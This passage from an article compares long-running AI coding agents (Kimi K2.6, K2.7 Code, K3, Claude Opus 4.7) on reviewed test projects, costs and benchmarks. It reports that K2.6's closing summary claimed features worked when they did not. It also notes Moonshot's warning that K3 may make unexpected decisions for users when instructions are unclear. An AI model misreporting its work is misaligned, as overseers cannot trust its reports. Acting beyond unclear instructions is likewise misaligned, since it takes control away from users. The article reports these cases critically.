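The prompt told each model to work on its own until the project was complete, run its tests and make sure that everything worked. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 31 tests and K2.6 wrote 20, and both models reported that all their tests passed. Kilo's reviewers then read the code and tried cases that the tests did not cover. They confirmed one bug in Opus 4.7's version and six problems in K2.6's:

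- **Priorities:** the service put steps in order within each job but not across jobs. When two jobs were waiting, it handed out a step with priority 10 before one with priority 100.
- **Live updates:** a user who wanted to follow a job received its past events and then nothing more. K2.6 had written a function for sending new events but never connected it.
- **Expired leases:** a worker could still report success after its lease had run out, when another worker might already be repeating the step.
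- **Error codes:** the service returned the wrong code when a workflow had no active version.
- **Valid input:** it rejected some kinds of data that the specification allows.
- **Installation:** the command for building the finished program failed, so the documented way of starting the service did not work.

The bug in Opus 4.7's version appeared only when two leases in the same job expired together. The service correctly marked the job as failed and blocked its other steps, but then made one of those steps available again.

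K2.6's problems were more basic. In its closing summary, it described scheduling and live updates as working, but a user would have noticed within minutes that the updates stopped. The model had not written tests for these features, so its perfect score on its own tests was weak evidence. Moonshot's claim about the 140 compiler tests is more convincing if the tests came from a contest or a course.

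Kilo scored Opus 4.7 at 91 out of 100 and K2.6 at 68. The list of faults is more useful than these scores, because Kilo chose the weights and tested each model only once. Kilo also has a commercial interest. Its *Kimi K2.6 Has Arrived* promoted the model as available in Kilo's products and praised its "stamina and reliability" for long coding tasks. Kilo's later test was much less flattering to K2.6, which makes the results more believable. Still, several readers commenting on Kilo's site asked for the specification so that they could repeat the comparison.

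### Reviewing and undoing an agent's work

K2.6's version of the service cost $0.67 and Opus 4.7's cost $3.56. Darko from Kilo concludes that K2.6 is a real option for people who review its code carefully. But the $2.89 saving covers less than three minutes of an engineer's time at $60 an hour, so K2.6 is cheaper only if finding and fixing its additional faults takes less time than that. The price difference matters more for prototypes, where some faults are acceptable, and for very large jobs.

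So a run without human intervention can leave people with a lot of work afterwards. In the exchange-core run, K2.6 modified more than 4,000 lines. At 300 lines an hour, a person would need over 13 hours to review them, about as long as the agent took to write them. Multithreaded code takes longer to check than most code, and the reviewer has no colleague to ask why a change was necessary.

Moonshot has not said how K2.6 recorded its changes. If it saved each of its 12 optimisation strategies as a separate change, with the test results and measured speed, a reviewer could reject one and keep the others. Otherwise, if everything was saved as a single change, the reviewer would first have to work out which lines belonged together.

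Keeping changes separate also makes it easier to return to an earlier version when a fault appears later. Version control can restore the old code in seconds, but it cannot undo what the faulty code did. If a modified trading engine miscalculated balances for a week, its owners would have to restore the old program and then correct every affected account. For that, they would need a complete record of orders and a copy of the data from before the change.

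Agents that act directly on live systems are riskier still, because Git can't restore a deleted database or recall a sent message. Moonshot's infrastructure team let K2.6 monitor systems and respond to incidents for five days. For this kind of work, requiring a person's approval for actions the agent can't undo is safer, despite the delay.

### K2.7 Code and Kimi K3

Moonshot released K2.7 Code, a version for programming, in June 2026. On the first version of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, it solved three of the 46 tasks, while K2.6 solved none. This is weak evidence of progress, because if the two models were equally good, K2.7 Code would still get all three successes about one time in eight.

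Other results from Li and colleagues support the same conclusion, however. K2.7 Code processed 17% fewer tokens per task than K2.6, and its attempts cost 13% less. It was also much less likely to give up at the start of a task. When it stopped early, it scored 0.51 on average, compared with 0.11 for K2.6. On one database task it stopped at 0.92, apparently treating the task as finished.

Kimi K3 followed in July 2026, with 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2.6. Moonshot again published examples of long runs, with more information about the conditions. In one test, several models had up to 24 hours to speed up kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. The models had the same four tasks and identical environments. According to *Kimi K3*, K3 did about as well as Claude Fable 5 and clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol and two older models. The comparison with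 other models makes this test better evidence than the Zig run, which K2.6 carried out alone. Moonshot also admits that some of the programs gained speed by calculating slightly less precisely, though within limits Moonshot had set.

K3 also wrote a compiler called MiniTriton, which translates programs to run on Nvidia's graphics processors. Moonshot reports that, on the benchmarks MiniTriton supports, its compiled programs ran at least as fast as those from Triton, an established compiler for the same purpose. The company also used MiniTriton to train a small language model, and the training closely followed the reference. K2.6's SysY compiler has no published speed comparison or training result like these. MiniTriton builds on MLIR, an existing compiler toolkit. Moonshot does not say in its post how long K3 took to write MiniTriton.

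In its longest published run, K3 spent 48 hours designing a chip for a very small language model. The design fits in four square millimetres and generates over 8,700 tokens per second in simulation. Moonshot calls it an early proof of concept and has not reported manufacturing the chip.

Some of K3's listed limitations matter when it runs unattended. Because Moonshot trained it on long and difficult tasks, it may make unexpected decisions for the user when an instruction is unclear. Moonshot recommends setting explicit limits in the instructions. K3 can also become unstable if the harness does not send back all of its earlier reasoning.

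Outside tests confirm that K3 is much better than K2.6 at long tasks. K3 came third in the second version of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, solving 17 of 77 tasks, while GPT-6 Astra solved 37. In Kilo's *Kimi K3 + Grok 4.5 Built the Same Database*, K3 planned a database and Grok 4.5 wrote it. Their version passed 64 of 65 checks. Claude Opus 5 planned and wrote its own version, which passed the same number at about 25 times the price. Kilo wrote the crash tests before the models started, so they could not adapt the tests to their own code.

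The table compares K2.6 with newer models. K2.6's first two scores come from Moonshot, its SWE-Marathon limit comes from that benchmark's designers, and all the other figures come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-Marathon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.2 | 66.7 | At most 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.1 | 60.3 | 5.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 86.2 | 86.4 | 35.9 |
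| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.8 | 85.9 | 42.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.7 | 87.4 | 48.7 |

The harnesses differ, so small gaps between scores mean little. Moonshot reports a SWE-Marathon score of 42.0 for K3, six points higher than the one in the table, but with five attempts at each of 20 tasks, a difference of that size could easily be chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro and K2.6 had similar scores on the shorter tests in April, so Gemini's 5.9% on SWE-Marathon suggests that K2.6's true success rate there may be far below 30%.

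K2.6 is still much cheaper to use than K3. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, found that K3 wrote 120,000 tokens per task in its AA-Briefcase test, while K2.6 wrote 42,000. K3 also costs $15 per million output tokens, compared with $4 for K2.6 at launch. The output for one task therefore costs about $1.80 with K3 and about 17 cents with K2.6.
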